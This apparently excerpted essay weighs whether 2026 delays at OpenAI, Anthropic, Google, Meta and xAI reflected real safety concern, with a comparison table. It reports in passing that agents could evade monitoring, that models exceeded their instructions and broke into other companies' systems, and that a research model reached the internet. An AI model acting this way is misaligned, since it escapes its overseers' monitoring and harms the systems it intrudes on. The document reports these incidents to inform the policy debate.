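OpenAI's safeguards had other weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, disclosed what they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since fixed every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

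During the pause, on September 28, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI needed to balance against unauthorised behaviour. The delay protected the product as well as the public, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

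The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when OpenAI had an obvious reason to look responsible. But it also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, the natural place to launch a new model. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the timing. Genuine concern is the more likely explanation, because a company that wanted only good publicity would probably have preferred a launch.

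### OpenAI's postponed share sale

On September 11, Altman decided that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which delayed fundraising rather than a model release. He said that OpenAI didn't "feel pressure" to go public. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, points out that a private company can spend more freely on safety and infrastructure without pressure from public shareholders. It also doesn't have to publish the accounts and governance details that would help customers judge it.

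OpenAI was reportedly leaning towards going public in 2027 even before the Hugging Face breach. Staying private also helped that autumn, because a listed company that had to correct its revenue figures as sharply as OpenAI did in October could have expected shareholder lawsuits.

The postponement had little visible cost, because OpenAI could still seek private money at a higher valuation than before the breach. It is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would sacrifice much for safety, although it may have reduced the pressure to show good sales every quarter.

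### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

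Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a sacrifice this was. After pretraining, a lab spends months on reinforcement learning and other refinements, so it may have a natural gap before it starts the next model. A reader raised this possibility in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) and asked whether the announcement was "safety-washing". Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which a natural gap between models would not explain as easily.

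The outside evaluators, who Amodei says have begun work at Anthropic, could settle the question by comparing the old training schedule with the new one. Their confirmation would be stronger evidence than any statement from the company.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a broader restraint, a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Lotz also lists paused launches among Anthropic's voluntary measures. A lab that holds back a finished model loses sales immediately, while customers notice a delay in pretraining only much later, when the next model arrives late.

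Anthropic completed its share sale eleven days before the delay was announced. Most investors bought before they heard about the delay, so the price they paid doesn't show whether they would have minded it.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait gives staff time to examine the model first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

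In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost absurdly small. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop but proposes to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading the new essay, he thought slowing to 85 would be a fairer comparison. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that once AI begins to improve itself, it will need six more generations to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days.

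Even that overstates the delay to Anthropic, because its researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes them 20% faster. Over 14 days without it, they lose 2.8 days' work at the old speed, which they could make up in about two and a third days at the new speed. If the new model made them twice as fast, the wait would set them back by a week. The wait therefore delays Anthropic little now, but would delay it more as models became better at research, which is when a speed limit would matter most. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, which is a fair description on these figures.

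OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours after Amodei's essay. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI wanted companies to prove they had suitable safeguards as their models crossed capability thresholds, partly so that more careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. The proposals were less detailed than Anthropic's and included no similar waiting period.

### Delays at Google, Meta and xAI

The best-known delays at the other three labs had different causes. Google's longest followed an embarrassment in February 2024, when Gemini produced historically absurd pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. Demis Hassabis hoped to restore the feature within weeks, but it didn't return until the end of August, and at first only for paying users. Google held back this one feature for six months, much longer than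 OpenAI paused any training over a model that had broken into other companies' systems. That supports the view that labs work hardest on the failures everybody can see, though a single feature is also much easier to give up than a frontier model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety report. Google said the early version was experimental, but anyone could use it.

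Meta delayed models mostly because they performed poorly. In May 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the largest Llama 4 model because its engineers were struggling to improve it. In March 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta had postponed another model, which had done worse than competitors' models in internal tests. Meta released Muse Spark the following month.

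xAI often missed the release dates Musk set. He promised Grok 3 for the end of 2024, but it arrived in February 2025, and he later moved Grok 5 from the end of 2025 into 2026. He didn't attribute these delays to safety. xAI also didn't delay Grok 4 when the previous version praised Hitler. It launched the new model a day later, on July 9, 2025, and didn't publish a safety report until August.

These cases don't prove that the three labs are less careful than OpenAI and Anthropic. Google can postpone a model without telling anyone, and its shareholders may never ask why. OpenAI was under public scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic wanted governments to adopt its ideas, so both had more reason to announce a delay. But the best-known delays at labs inside larger firms aren't evidence that those labs are more careful because they have more to lose.

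### Scarce chips, regulators and weak models

A shortage of computing capacity could have influenced OpenAI's September pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A lab that is turning customers away loses less by stopping training, because it may be able to use some of its training chips to serve them. But half a million extra subscribers would have brought in only $100 million a month, or about 3% of OpenAI's revenue, which seems too little to justify stopping work on its best models. The pause also came right after a security incident.

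Regulators gave OpenAI a stronger incentive to be cautious. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, describes American lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill just as OpenAI slowed Astra. The government had shown in June that it could force a model offline within hours. OpenAI would have had reason to fear another such order even if its managers had no safety concerns.

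Officials can also delay a product directly, sometimes for much longer than a lab's own pauses. In June 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator asked Meta not to train its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta postponed the launch of its AI assistant in the European Union until March 2025, nine months after the request. The regulator was concerned with privacy, so the delay did not reduce the risk of a cyberattack.

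A lab may also say that it needs more safety tests when its model is merely disappointing. Some people suspected this in July 2025, when Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open model that might have overshadowed it. OpenAI released the model on August 5 and also published a study in which its researchers had trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. So OpenAI did carry out serious tests, whether or not Kimi K2 influenced the date.

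### The main decisions compared

The table separates the event that came before each decision from the reason the lab gave for it.

| Date | Decision | What came before | Stated reason | Cost to the lab | What competitors did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI reportedly fits GPT-4o's safety tests into a week | A Google event due the next day | Denied cutting corners | No delay; later lawsuits | Google presented new Gemini models |
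| December 2025 | OpenAI declares a "code red" | Google's gains with Gemini 3 | Improve ChatGPT | Later advertising and assistant | Google kept releasing new models |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Tests showing strong hacking ability | Give defenders a head start | Nine weeks of wider sales | OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model |
| July to September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training, then releases Astra in stages | Hugging Face breach; Astra's test results | Strengthen safeguards | Two-week pause; Astra some weeks late | Anthropic loosened its safeguards |
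| September 2026 | Anthropic cuts interventions | Customers' complaints | Fewer needless refusals | No delay; possibly more misuse | OpenAI limited Astra |
| September 11, 2026 | OpenAI rules out a listing that year | Security incidents; earlier doubts about timing | Safety made the moment "ill-advised" | Later access to public investors | Anthropic listed in November |
| September 20 to October 1, 2026 | OpenAI pauses training again | A research model reached the internet | Add safeguards | Eleven days | Anthropic delayed pretraining from November |
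| September 28, 2026 | OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns; recent incidents | Model "didn't quite meet the bar" | A planned launch | Anthropic kept selling Fable |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic delays pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed shared limits |
| From November 30, 2026 | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Fast progress in AI research | First step towards a speed limit | Slightly slower research | Too early to tell |

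### Whether caution came before an incident

OpenAI paused training twice, both times after incidents. It delayed GPT-6.1 before customers could use the model, but only after other models had exceeded their instructions. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview based on tests alone. It delayed pretraining before any known theft of its weights, though it had already disclosed four break-ins by its own models.

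Waiting after an incident can be reasonable, because managers may realize after a breach that haste is riskier than they had thought. But OpenAI could have learned about its agents with less disruption by monitoring them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that keeping close track of agents' records was "101 of agent monitoring", meaning any lab should have been doing it.

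Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude may have hurt it more than early caution hurt any other lab. The company had a working version in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT, but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, which set off a race anyway. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, and three years later ChatGPT's audience was still far larger. Nobody knows whether Claude would have become as popular if it had come out earlier, but every lab could see that Anthropic had waited and fallen behind.

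### How long the delays were

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half of its lead, and OpenAI's eleven days in September are about an eighth. Amodei thinks Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over them.

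A partial pause sets a lab back by less than the length of the pause. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and Anthropic's researchers could prepare their next model while they waited to train it. A delay also matters less when competitors have just had one. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. If Anthropic started level with OpenAI and its delay lasted exactly six weeks, it would fall 17 days behind rather than 42. If OpenAI's largest training run really waited 38 days in the summer and another 11 in September, Anthropic would be a week ahead.

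OpenAI's sales grew quickly in the quarter when both pauses happened, but customers may not notice lost training time until a later model is late or worse than it could have been. Six weeks gave alignment research only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei thought so valuable.
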